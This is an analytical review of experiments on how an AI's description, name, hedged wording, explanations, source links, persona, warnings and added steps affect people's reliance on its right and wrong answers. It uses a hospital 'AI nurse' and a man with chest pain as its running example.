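The clearest effect of an AI's description on how people respond to it comes from a very small experiment. In *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025) gave 42 university students practice job interviews. Days later, the students read transcripts of their answers and rated how concise and anxious they had been. They then saw scores from trained researchers, which they believed came from an AI, and rated the answers again.

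Half of the students read that a graduate student had built the AI using a simple method and 150 interview transcripts. The others read that Meta's AI research division had built it as a deep neural network and trained it on 63 million news articles as well as interview transcripts. The researchers labelled the first model "Basic" and the second "Advanced". Both groups received scores produced in the same way.

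Students who believed they were using Meta's model moved their own ratings further towards the AI's (P = .004) and ended up closer to it (P = .007). They also said they were more willing to apply its feedback in future interviews (P = .044). The researchers tested six outcomes, so one could look significant by chance. The two results on ratings would remain significant after a standard correction for six tests, but the one on willingness would not.

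Unlike the participants in most of the other experiments, these students changed their judgments without clearly changing their trust in the system. The Meta group reported slightly more trust, but the difference could have been chance, and 42 people may have been too few to detect a real one. Researchers who measured only trust might have concluded that the description didn't matter.

Three things may explain why this description worked when the title "AI nurse" did not. The contrast between a student project and a product from one of the world's largest technology companies was extreme. Students had to pass a quiz on the description before continuing, so they knew it much better than most people know the claims on a website. And the question of how anxious someone sounded has no obvious right answer. A patient with a vague symptom is in a similar position, because he can interpret the feeling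 in more than one way and an adviser is offering an interpretation.

The experiment shows that people can give more weight to identical output because of what they are told about its source. It can't show which part of the description mattered, because the developer, the method, the data and the label all changed together. It also included no deliberately wrong scores. Trained raters had produced the scores, so moving towards those attributed to Meta's model might have made the students' view of themselves more accurate.

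#### A hospital's name

No experiment described so far tested the claim that matters most for the AI nurse, that a hospital backs it. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research on systems that an organisation offers through its own channels, such as an airline's service chatbot or a hospital's medical assistant. They found few direct studies of such systems and describe the effect of a branded interface as understudied. Most of the 18 experiments they list examined related uses of AI. Researchers varied features such as explanations, sources, warnings and polite wording, but not the name of the organisation behind the system.

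Blanchard and colleagues argue that marketing can suppress the scepticism a company's disclaimer is supposed to create, because promoting a tool as reliable or vetted invites people to treat its answers as already checked. This is plausible, and Atlantic Health's launch combined promotion with a disclaimer. But they are arguing about what marketing could do, and they accept that the effect of labels is an open question. Some people may believe a hospital's praise of its own product, while others may discount it as advertising.

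Their review also distinguishes between doubting an answer, verifying it against another source and acting on it, which the argument from lost checks tends to treat as one thing. Experiments usually record only whether people act on the answer. The argument starts from verification, but none of the experiments on descriptions recorded whether participants consulted a second source. If a title made patients check less often, but they could rarely have caught the error anyway, their final decisions would look the same with or without the title.

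### Product names

Users see an AI system's name more often than any other claim to authority. They see "AI nurse" each time they open the chat, even if they never read the hospital's press release. A name also implies authority without giving a figure that anyone could compare with the evidence.

Tesla's "Autopilot" is a familiar example outside medicine. The name can suggest that the car drives itself, but the software only assists the driver, who must stay attentive. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses Tesla as a case study of how users' own biases contribute to over-reliance.

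A survey could ask drivers what they think they can safely do in a car with "Autopilot" and in one with a plainer name for the same functions. Different answers would show that the name misleads people, which would be enough to justify a complaint about deceptive advertising. They wouldn't show how long drivers take their eyes off the road, because what drivers say on a questionnaire may differ from what they do, as with the pilots and the false fire warning. Drivers might call something safe that they would be too nervous to do at 70 miles an hour.

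"Nurse" covers a wider range of skills than "Autopilot", so the name could lead patients to bring the chatbot more kinds of problems, including ones it handles badly, even if they trusted each answer no more than before. None of the experiments measured this, because the researchers chose the questions. A promising test would be to present the same answers under the names "ChatGPT" and "ChatGPT Health". Both products share OpenAI's familiar brand, so this would isolate the effect of the added word much better than comparing ChatGPT with an unknown nurse.

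### Beliefs and behaviour

The experiments differ in both the claims they made and the responses they recorded, which explains part of their disagreement.

| Experiment | Claim | Measure | Wrong answers? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Adviser extensively tested, or still in testing | Behaviour: changed answers | Yes, but no separate results | 1.7 points more switching for the tested AI |
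| Bhattacharya and colleagues | AI's true accuracy, disclosed or hidden | Behaviour: switched guesses | Yes | Disclosure cut reliance on weak AIs only |
| Manne | AI highly competent, or a neutral description | Ratings: trust and willingness to rely | Described, not experienced | More trust, but not after major errors |
| *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* | "AI nurse" or ChatGPT | Ratings: credibility and whether to follow advice | No | No clear difference |
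| Chen and colleagues | Models as machines, tools or companions | Beliefs, and behaviour: agreement with answers | Yes | Beliefs changed, overall agreement did not |
| Chu and colleagues | Meta's advanced model or a student's basic one | Ratings of own interview, and trust | No | Ratings moved towards the AI, trust did not clearly change |

Descriptions of an AI seem to change what people believe about it more easily than what they do with its answers. Chen and colleagues suggest this conclusion themselves, and their study provides the best evidence for it because they measured both beliefs and behavior in the same people. The small effect in the aircraft experiment and the higher trust in the Buffalo experiment are consistent with this conclusion, but comparing them proves little because they used different claims and different people.

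The interview experiment is the main exception and a reason not to treat the pattern as universal, although rating one's own performance is somewhere between a belief and an action. The pattern may also be partly due to how the outcomes were measured. A video that made everyone slightly more trusting could raise their ratings on a seven-point scale but leave nearly all of their choices between two answers unchanged.

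These results weaken the argument from lost checks but don't refute it. Its supporters can no longer assume that calling a chatbot a nurse makes patients accept many more of its mistakes. But the evidence hasn't ruled this out, because the only experiment on the title included no mistakes for participants to accept, and the experiments that did include mistakes didn't test a medical title or a hospital's name. The results do less to weaken the argument from the hospital's invitation.

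All these experiments also gave AI advice to people who had not sought it. A hospital's name may have its largest effect earlier, when someone decides whether to ask the AI nurse, phone a doctor or wait. Suppose that 1,000 people having heart attacks would consult the plain chatbot, but 3,000 would consult the AI nurse because they trust the hospital. If both products wrongly tell 20 of every 1,000 users to stay at home, and half of those users do so, 10 people stay at home because of the chatbot and 30 because of the nurse, although both groups are equally likely to follow the advice. The nurse's 2,000 extra users also receive 1,960 correct answers. Whether the hospital's name helps or harms these extra users overall depends on how many would otherwise have called an ambulance.

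## Which interface features increase reliance on wrong answers

If the hospital renamed its AI nurse, the man with chest pain would still get a fluent, confident answer with reasons, perhaps a list of medical websites, and good wishes. Each of these features can make an answer seem authoritative even if the chatbot claims no expertise. If they affect patients more than the name does, the hospital could make its chatbot safer by changing them, while keeping the same name and model.

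Some features help people check an answer, while others make it look so complete that checking seems pointless. We can tell these apart by measuring how often people follow right answers and wrong answers separately. A feature that helps people check should lead them to follow fewer wrong answers but nearly as many right ones. One that only makes answers look better will lead people to follow more of both, and one that only makes people wary will lead them to follow fewer of both.

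### Confident and hedged wording

A patient who lacks the medical knowledge to check an answer can still go by how sure it sounds. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers that opened with different phrases. They relied on the answer 4 percent of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 percent after "I'm pretty sure it's", and 92 percent after "I'm completely sure it's". The neutral "I would answer it's" got 68 percent. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase. Small differences therefore mean little, but the gap between 4 and 92 percent is far too large to be chance.

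Unlike those figures, an experiment that Microsoft cites in its advice to designers separates right answers from wrong ones. In September 2023, researchers gave 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any other source. Some participants had no AI. The others saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. One group saw the answers without hedges. For two other groups, the researchers added a hedge to half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

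| Group and wording | Wrong answers followed | Right answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges in any answer | 67% | 89% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 56% | 92% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 48% | 89% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 67% | 95% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 52% | 83% |

The first-person hedge reduced the share of wrong answers people followed by about 8 percentage points and the share of right answers by 3. The impersonal hedge reduced the share of wrong answers followed by 15 points, but also reduced the share of right answers by 12. The researchers had not planned this breakdown, and fewer than 100 people in each group saw hedges, so the difference between the two hedges may not replicate. People in the first-person group also followed fewer wrong answers that had no hedge, perhaps because the hedges on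 other questions had reminded them that the system could be wrong.

On the questions the AI got wrong, people who worked without AI had an error rate of 35 percent. The AI's wrong answers raised that rate by about 32 points in the group that saw no hedges, but by only about 13 points when an answer carried a first-person hedge. Overall, people without AI did slightly better than any group that had it, which isn't surprising because half of the AI's answers were wrong.

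The researchers placed the hedges at random, so people couldn't use them to judge whether a particular answer was right. A chatbot that hedged mainly when it was likely to be wrong should do better, since people would reject fewer right answers. The reverse pattern would be dangerous. If the AI nurse hedged a right answer about cholesterol but sounded certain in a wrong answer about the strained muscle, the wrong answer would seem safer to trust.

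Hedging can also hurt a product commercially. On a five-point scale, people's willingness to use the system was 3.25 with no hedges and 2.91 with first-person hedges, though impersonal hedges did not reduce it. A few participants took the hedges for something other than honest doubt, such as a way for the system to escape responsibility for errors. A patient who reads "I'm not sure, but" as legal boilerplate has little reason to check the answer. Microsoft warns designers that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises testing them with a system's actual users.

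### Explanations

Chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked. An explanation can expose a mistake by giving readers steps to check, but it can also satisfy readers who can't check them.

The clearest measurement comes from an August 2024 experiment with 308 American adults. They answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, after seeing a reply to each from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither, and each participant saw every combination of correctness, explanation and sources once.

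| What came with the answer | Wrong answers followed | Right answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 67% |
| Explanation | 83% | 78% |
| Source links | 68% | 73% |
| Explanation and source links | 77% | 80% |

In some rows, people followed more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The relevant result is the change between rows. Adding an explanation made people follow more answers, both right and wrong, as one would expect of a feature that makes answers look better.

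Explanations also made wrong answers seem better justified. On a seven-point scale, people rated the justification for a wrong answer at 2.8 without an explanation and 5.5 with one. Explained right answers also scored 5.5, so people found the reasons for false answers just as good as the reasons for true ones. Explanations also made people less likely to question wrong answers further. Without an explanation, 65 percent of people who saw a wrong answer wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28 percent when there was one. A follow-up question such as "could it be my heart?" may be the only check a man alone at home makes on a chatbot's answer.

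Answer length may account for part of this. The explained answers were paragraphs of up to 180 words and the bare ones were single sentences, so either the reasons or the amount of text could have impressed people. At least one participant wanted reasons, complaining that the single-sentence answers did not explain how Theta had reached its conclusion.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's explanations with a search engine as aids to fact-checking. The 80 participants worked faster with the explanations than with the search engine and were about as accurate overall, but they relied on the model too much when its explanation was wrong. Having the model argue both for and against each claim reduced this over-reliance, but people still did not do significantly better than with the search engine. Showing explanations alongside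 search results gave no benefit over search results alone.

An explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes explanations that people find plausible from ones that are faithful to the model's process, and warns that an unfaithful explanation can give people unjustified confidence. For example, the AI nurse could write a plausible paragraph about muscle strain that had little to do with why it failed to suspect a heart attack.

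#### Trust and responsibility

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues investigated why explanations have this effect. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants first made their own guess and could change it after seeing an AI's recommendation, which was wrong half the time. Half the participants also saw which of the car's features had raised or lowered the AI's estimate, according to an approximation of the model.

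The explanations made the AI seem more transparent. Matschak and colleagues found that, among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible for the outcome, those who found it more transparent were less likely to drop a correct guess for a wrong recommendation. But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust its competence more and hold it more responsible, and both were associated with more of these harmful switches. This second pattern was stronger, so overall, people who found the AI more transparent were more likely to drop a correct guess for a wrong recommendation.

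There is only weak evidence for this account, in which a patient thinks he understands the AI nurse's reasoning, concludes that it is competent, and leaves the decision to it, though the account is plausible. The correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful changes was only 0.105, which could easily be chance with 200 people. Participants rated the AI after finishing the task, so some may have called it competent because they had already followed it. Matschak and colleagues stress that the paths through trust and responsibility were significant only for harmful changes, but the overall association with perceived transparency was almost identical for helpful changes (0.174) and harmful ones (0.173). This suggests that people followed the AI more in general, and gives little reason to think that explanations draw them towards its errors in particular.

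### Source links and evidence

Source links were the only feature in the Theta experiment that improved agreement rates for both wrong and right answers. Adding them to a bare answer reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78 to 68 percent and raised agreement with right answers from 67 to 73 percent. Adding an explanation as well raised agreement with wrong answers back to 77 percent.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on any of the links. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked found the right answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for people who had links but did not click. Most of those who clicked still agreed with the wrong answer. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may already have been more careful.

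Links to sources can make an answer look well supported even if nobody opens them. Several participants said that sources made Theta more credible. The researchers had made sure that the links were real and relevant, and the linked pages were mostly accurate. But chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't support what they say, and those links could make a wrong answer more convincing.

Checking also helps only if people find something better. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, had 199 people answer six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. A button on the page opened a web search, and a browser extension recorded the sites people visited. The number of ordinary websites people opened did not predict whether they got the answer right, whereas consulting another AI tool did. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions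 on which search results mislead, so this is a hard test of web searching. (One asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The answer is a tigress, but the chatbot's wrong answer was the Anopheles mosquito.)

Of the 199 people in that experiment, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Yazan and colleagues conclude that whether someone checks depends mainly on the person and much less on the answer. If so, links would mostly help patients who would have looked things up anyway, and adding them to bad advice would do little for patients who never check.

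#### Putting the evidence beside the answer

People may check an AI's answers more if checking takes less effort. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess eight claims with the help of an AI's verdict. One claim was that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, two evidence documents were one click away in the same window. Nearly two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none.

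Explanations made people less likely to open all the evidence, with 55 to 57 percent of those who saw one doing so, compared with 83 percent of those who saw none. But explanations did not clearly lead people to accept more of the AI's wrong verdicts. People accepted 36 percent of them without an explanation, 39 percent with an explanation of the verdict, and 32 percent with an explanation of why the AI was uncertain, and these differences were not statistically significant.

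This is the best evidence against the view that explanations always increase over-reliance. When people can see the evidence behind an explanation, they may notice that it doesn't support the explanation, as some of Warren and colleagues' participants said they did. But the task encouraged this, because participants had to choose for each claim between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, which reminded them that they could reject the verdict. In an earlier trial version, people had concentrated on the evidence and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers also told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable, which someone searching the web can't assume. The 36 percent is therefore not comparable with the much higher rates in the Theta experiment.

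The AI nurse could do something similar by showing the relevant passage of the hospital's triage protocol next to its answer. If that passage said that new chest tightness in a 58-year-old man needs urgent assessment, the man could see that it contradicted the answer without having to leave the page or decide which website to believe.

#### Visible contradictions

Three of the 12 wrong explanations in the Theta experiment happened to contradict themselves. For example, the answer to the question about Brazil was yes, but the explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, making Brazil's share roughly half. People followed 70 percent of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 percent when it was consistent. Only three questions produced contradictions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the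 gap.

The result is mainly a warning against editing a chatbot's replies to read smoothly without making them more accurate. A hospital that did this would remove contradictions, which are one of the few signs of error that a patient can spot without medical knowledge.

### Warmth and personas

A friendly chatbot might make people less wary, since arguing with someone kind feels rude, or make them feel it is on their side. Yazan and colleagues tested this by giving half of their participants a neutral chatbot and half a warm one. The warm chatbot gave answers with the same content, but began them with "Amazing question!" and added emojis and emotional words.

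After adjusting for differences such as trust and familiarity with the topic, the warm style roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer. Yazan and colleagues present this as an effect of warmth on over-reliance, but the estimate for right answers was almost as large. It narrowly missed statistical significance (P = .057), while the estimate for wrong answers narrowly reached it (P = .030). That difference is too small to suggest that warmth increases agreement only with wrong answers. It is more likely that people agreed somewhat more with the warm chatbot whether its answer was right or wrong.

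Warmth did not clearly make people less accurate when the chatbot was wrong, either. This may be partly because each question had four options, so people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could pick another wrong one. The difference between the chatbots was also fairly small, since people already rated the neutral one 4.8 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.7 for the warm one.

A hospital might instead give its chatbot a clinical manner, which can suggest expertise without a title. *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) compared a scientific manner with a friendly one in a scripted conversation about coffee and the heart. The friendly version said filtered coffee was "tastier too!", while the scientific one called it "less atherogenic than boiled coffee". The styles came across as intended in a separate test, where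 28 of the 42 people who chose a role for the scientific version called it a health expert, compared with 11 of 44 for the friendly one.

The interface feature had no significant effect on how often people agreed with the chatbot or how accurate they were. This is weak evidence that the feature has no effect, because the experiment had only 57 participants and each conversation contained one false statement. With fewer than 30 people per group judging an error, the experiment could have missed a difference of 20 percentage points.

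Degachi and colleagues found that people returned to the source pages more often in the friendly condition, and they call persona design a promising way to encourage checking. The result is fragile, because two thirds of participants clicked on nothing and four people, who each loaded source pages more than 20 times, account for at least two fifths of all visits. One participant was satisfied because the chatbot had supplied links, but added "I did not double check it". There is not yet good evidence on whether a clinical manner makes patients follow more wrong advice.

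### Commands and alerts

A chatbot that tells a man with chest tightness to "rest and see how it feels tomorrow" replaces his judgment with an instruction. It could instead alert him that chest tightness can have serious causes and ask him to think about who could examine him, which would leave the decision with him and make clear that it matters.

Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested two kinds of AI help with about 300 chess players from 55 countries. Depending on the game, an AI showed players the best move at critical moments, only flagged those moments as important, or gave no help. Players did better with either kind of help than with none. Showing them the move helped most at that moment, but they then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. The alerts helped less at first but led to stronger play afterwards.

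The AI always recommended the best move, so the experiment can't show whether people follow bad instructions more often than bad alerts. But it shows that even correct instructions can leave people less ready to think for themselves at the next step. A patient who has followed an AI nurse's instructions all week may be slower to notice that today's advice doesn't fit his symptoms, though a chess game is very different from several days of illness, and the result may not carry over.

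Alerts also suit experts better than novices. An alert alone gave expert players over 70 percent of the benefit of being shown the move, while weaker players often needed to know what to do. Most patients are novices. Poulidis and colleagues accept that instructions are better when speed matters, as when a pilot is about to collide with another aircraft. Speed also matters for a man having a heart attack, and "call an ambulance now" will help him more than a prompt to reflect. A maker could apply this result by giving direct instructions to seek urgent care and being more tentative when telling people to stay at home.

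### What a maker could change

The evidence is strongest for source links, because a fairly large experiment varied them at random and found opposite effects on right and wrong answers. Hedged wording has the next strongest evidence. Both kinds of hedge had an effect on wrong answers, but the analysis was unplanned. The Theta experiment and Si and colleagues both found that explanations increased reliance on wrong answers, but Warren and colleagues found no such effect when people could see the evidence. The evidence that contradictions make people more cautious rests largely on a few questions, and the evidence that warmth increases reliance on wrong answers rests largely on one borderline result. Among the features tested with wrong answers, personas have the weakest evidence, and the chess experiment did not test wrong advice.

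A strong effect on wrong answers is not enough to make a change worthwhile, because most of a good chatbot's answers are right. Suppose an AI nurse gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and patients respond as people did in the experiments on hedges and Theta:

| Change | Wrong answers followed | Right answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| Add source links to explained answers | 3 fewer | 16 more |
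| Add a first-person hedge to every answer | 4 fewer | about 29 fewer |
| Remove explanations but keep the links | 4 fewer | about 62 fewer |

These numbers are only illustrative, since they come from systems that were wrong half the time, and the gain of 16 right answers rests on a difference of less than two percentage points. A missed heart attack also matters far more than a neglected tip about cholesterol, so for some kinds of question a maker could reasonably accept losing many right answers to prevent a few wrong ones. Even so, the table shows why links, or better still the evidence itself, are the safest thing to add. Hedges would reduce reliance on right answers much less if the chatbot could reserve them for answers that are likely to be wrong. Removing explanations doesn't seem worthwhile for a system this accurate, and placing the evidence above the explanation might keep most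 of the benefit of both. Dropping the emojis would probably reduce reliance on right and wrong answers by about the same proportion.

Links and hedges changed how often people accepted wrong answers by 6 to 15 percentage points. That is at least as large as any effect found in the experiments that tested stated claims about an AI and included wrong answers. Describing an AI as extensively tested, for example, changed people's answers in perhaps 3 or 4 percent more of the cases where it disagreed with them. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a regulator who inspected only the name on the login page would miss features that affect reliance on wrong answers more than the name does.

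Makers have little incentive to fix this. People in the Theta experiment rated answers with both links and explanations as the most useful, even though they followed fewer wrong answers when they got links alone. In the medical experiment, first-person hedges made people less keen to use the system. A hospital that judged its AI nurse by patient satisfaction would tend to keep the long, confident explanations and remove the hedges.

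## Whether warnings, disclaimers and added steps reduce over-reliance

A hospital that wanted to keep the name "AI nurse" could put the warning "This service can make mistakes" above the chat box. If the warning made patients as wary of the AI nurse as they are of a plain chatbot, the name would do no extra harm, and the hospital could fairly ask why its error limit should be lower than the chatbot's. It could also slow patients down, for instance by asking them what they think is wrong before the AI nurse replies, or it could publish how often the AI nurse is right.

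None of the experiments on these measures combined a warning with a claim of authority, so they can't show directly whether one cancels the other's effect. Most of them show how a measure changes people's responses to wrong answers, and whether it also leads them to reject right ones.

### Warnings at the start

In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 508 German adults to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles. Participants read a conversation on the subject between a user and a fictional chatbot, ChatAI. Some, chosen at random, also saw a disclaimer that ChatAI's data sources were unknown and its answers might be poor.

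The disclaimer did not significantly change how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. They rated it as slightly less objective, but the difference was too small to count under the threshold the researchers had set in advance. People's existing attitudes to chatbots mattered far more. The study had about a 92 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, so the disclaimer probably had no more than a small effect on these ratings.

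But these were ratings, and all of ChatAI's information was correct. People could have kept their good opinion of the chatbot and still checked its answers more carefully. A trial with medical students comes closer to measuring whether a warning has that effect. Blanchard and colleagues report that Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave students ChatGPT for diagnostic reasoning, with or without its standard notice that it can make mistakes. The notice did not change how much the students followed its advice.

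Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, got more encouraging results. Their participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the colour in the majority decided the diagnosis. An AI recommendation appeared above each picture. It was right for 50 of the 60 pictures and wrong for the other ten, which all had the same 60–40 mix of colours. Participants made these errors on those ten pictures:

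| Experiment | What participants read about AI | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | Nothing about accuracy | 29% |
| 1 | 80 percent of its recommendations are correct | 20% |
| 1 | 20 percent of its recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| 2 (198 adults) | It can help reduce human error | 30% |
| 2 | The same, plus a warning that it can be biased and wrong | 17% |
| 3 (243 adults) | It can help reduce human error | 35% |
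| 3 | The same, plus the warning | 32% |
| 3 | The warning, but no AI recommendations | 4% |

Vicente and Matute recommend stressing the risk of error over accuracy. Their first experiment only weakly supports this, because the gap between the results (13 and 20 percent) for the two ways of giving the same figure could easily be chance. The only clear difference was between people who read the error rate and people who read nothing about accuracy, and it appeared only in the second half of the task, when the uninformed group had begun to follow the AI more.

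The general warning, worded identically in both experiments, cut errors by 13 percentage points in the second but by only 3 in the third, where the reduction was not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that both results are compatible with a single effect of about 8 points, with a margin of error nearly as large. The warning therefore probably helps a little, but people given both the AI and the warning still made far more errors than people with no AI.

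The researchers then switched the AI off and showed more pictures. In the third experiment, people who had read the warning made errors on 15 percent of the pictures that the AI used to get wrong, compared with 24 percent for people who hadn't read it and 6 percent for people who had never had the AI. The difference between the warned and unwarned groups was again not statistically significant. Vicente and Matute still take this as evidence that warnings protect people from learning to repeat an AI's errors, and they may be right.

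The AI missed the disease for some participants and gave false alarms for others. In the second experiment, the warning cut errors from 35 to 15 percent among people whose AI gave false alarms, but only from 24 to 19 percent among people whose AI missed the disease. A missed disease is the kind of mistake that would keep the man with chest pain at home. The data can't establish that the warning worked less well for missed disease, and the third experiment showed no clear sign of this, but the larger reduction may not apply to his case.

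### What a warning needs in order to work

To explain their result, Greussing and colleagues suggest that the disclaimer was too generic and that people may have ignored it. It may also have come too early. When asked whether they had received information on the chatbot's data sources, 55 percent of participants answered incorrectly, but excluding them did not change the result. Vicente and Matute's warning in the second experiment was just as general, and their participants also read it only once, before starting. It did have a screen to itself, which may have made it harder to miss.

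A better explanation is that Vicente and Matute's participants could see for themselves when the AI was wrong. People without AI got only 4 percent of the crucial pictures wrong, so anyone who doubted a recommendation could check it by looking at the cells. This would also explain why people who were warned kept following the AI's correct recommendations, so that the warnings did no visible harm. Someone reading about nanoparticles and the man with chest pain have nothing to compare the answer with.

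People may also already know that AI makes mistakes. In the first tissue experiment, participants who had read nothing about accuracy estimated afterwards that the AI was wrong 22 percent of the time, close to the true 17 percent. Yet they followed its wrong recommendations more often than the other participants did. They needed to know which recommendations to doubt, and would have learned little from a general warning that the AI makes mistakes.

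Some evidence supports more specific warnings. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, in which descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. By contrast, Spearing and colleagues found that warning people about AI as a source raised their general scepticism but did not reduce the influence of particular pieces of AI misinformation.

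A specific warning for the AI nurse might read: "This service can mistake a heart attack for a strained muscle. If your chest feels tight, call an ambulance, whatever it replies." A patient could follow that without being able to judge the nurse's answer. But a hospital that knew about this failure could also program the nurse to send patients with chest tightness to emergency care, which would protect those who never read the warning. The hospital can also only write specific warnings about mistakes it has already found.

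### A reminder on every answer

A warning can also come with each piece of advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) asked about 400 American online workers to answer two reasoning questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for US law schools, and to estimate the number of objects, such as jellybeans, in two photographs. People answered alone, read a language model's advice and then answered again. Roughly half the advice was good and half was bad.

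One group got the plain advice. Another got the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it and adapt it to the problem. For a third group, the researchers highlighted the words that the model had been least sure of. The remaining group got the model's reasoning without its final answer, which they had to work out. On the LSAT questions, people whose first answer differed from the advice responded as follows:

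| Form of advice | Wrong advice followed | Right advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 66% |
| With a reminder to verify | 44% | 71% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 52% |
| Final answer left out | 37% | 58% |

Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice followed (P = .04). The evidence for each half of that improvement on its own is weaker, and the rise from 66 to 71 percent could well be due to chance. No measure improved the ratio on the estimation task, and none significantly improved people's overall accuracy on either task.

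Leaving out the final answer and highlighting both stopped more people from following wrong advice, but they also seem to have stopped more people from following right advice. Suppose an AI nurse gives 1,000 answers that contradict what patients first thought, and 100 of those answers are wrong. If patients behaved like the LSAT participants, highlighting would stop 18 of them from following a wrong answer and 126 from following a right one. Leaving out the final answer would stop 19 from following a wrong answer and 72 from following a right one. The figures of 126 and 72 are uncertain because neither underlying effect was statistically significant. But when most answers are right, making people even slightly less willing to follow them affects many patients. That could still be worthwhile for chest pain, where one wrong answer can kill, but it is hard to justify for questions about cholesterol.

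Bo and colleagues caution that the reminder might stop working as people learn to ignore it. Each participant saw it at most four times, whereas a patient with a chronic illness might see it every day for a year. They suggest showing it only when errors are especially likely, but this has the same difficulty as hedged wording, because the system must be able to estimate when it is likely to be wrong.

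Even so, a reminder might cancel the effect of an authority claim that adds only a few points. The reminder on the LSAT questions reduced the following of wrong advice by 12 points, and the general warning in the tissue experiments reduced it by about 8. In the aircraft experiment, a claim of extensive testing may have added 3 or 4 points, though the tasks are too different for simple subtraction. A warning would still leave most of the over-reliance that plain chatbots also cause, since people who saw the reminder still followed 44 percent of the wrong advice. That again favours a limit for every chatbot over one for the nurse chatbot alone.

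### Making people answer first

Some designers go further and make people think before they can accept an AI's advice, an approach called cognitive forcing. In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such steps with people making decisions about nutrition and found that they reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's explanations straight away. But Kokje, Lermer and colleagues point out in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026) that the 2021 study pooled the results for several steps, which makes it hard to tell what each contributed.

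Kokje and colleagues ran three experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same man. A real face-recognition model gave advice, which was right for 92.5 percent of the pairs. In the first experiment, 80 participants saw the advice automatically for half of the pairs. For the other half, they could press a key to see it, and they did so for 27 percent of those pairs.

People followed advice more when they had asked for it than when it appeared automatically. When they didn't ask, they avoided the model's mistakes but also missed its help, and their overall accuracy was about the same whether advice came on request or automatically. Anyone who types a question into a chatbot has already asked for advice, so requiring a key press would probably do little to protect the man with chest pain.

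A second experiment let people ask for the model's similarity score for the two faces. Those who asked followed the model's advice less, apparently because they already doubted it. This made them worse at the task when the advice was right and did not significantly help them when it was wrong.

In the last experiment, 86 people made their own decision first and saw the model's advice only if they had disagreed with it. They could then change their minds. The published percentages allow a comparison of how often people ended up agreeing with the model:

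| | Advice shown with the faces | Advice shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 94% | 96% |
| Model wrong | 28% | 38% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed and selective advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. That conclusion fits the experiments with the optional key better than this one. The reported fall in over-reliance, from 2.1 to 0.9 percent of all decisions, counts only people who saw the wrong advice. People whose own first answer matched the model's mistake saw no advice and had no reason to reconsider. When they are included, 2.8 percent of decisions ended in the same mistake the model made. Each condition had only three wrong predictions per person, so the exact figures are imprecise, though the difference was statistically significant.

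Suppose the AI nurse in the chest pain example asks the man what he thinks is wrong, and he types "pulled muscle, probably". The AI's wrong answer then confirms his guess, and he may feel surer than if he had never made one. Asking first helps people who start with the right answer. In the face experiment, 84 percent of those who had correctly disagreed with the model kept their answer. A human nurse who checks the software's decisions might therefore benefit from recording her own view first, but few patients know enough to benefit.

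#### People who give up

Added steps also lead some people to quit. In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy, gave British and American adults a series of everyday decisions. Of those who had no chatbot, 94 percent finished. The figure fell to 83 percent when a chatbot was available, 70 percent when people had to message it before answering each question, and 65 percent when they had to message it and it prompted them to reflect instead of giving an answer. Each reply took up to ten seconds, so waiting probably accounts for part of the drop.

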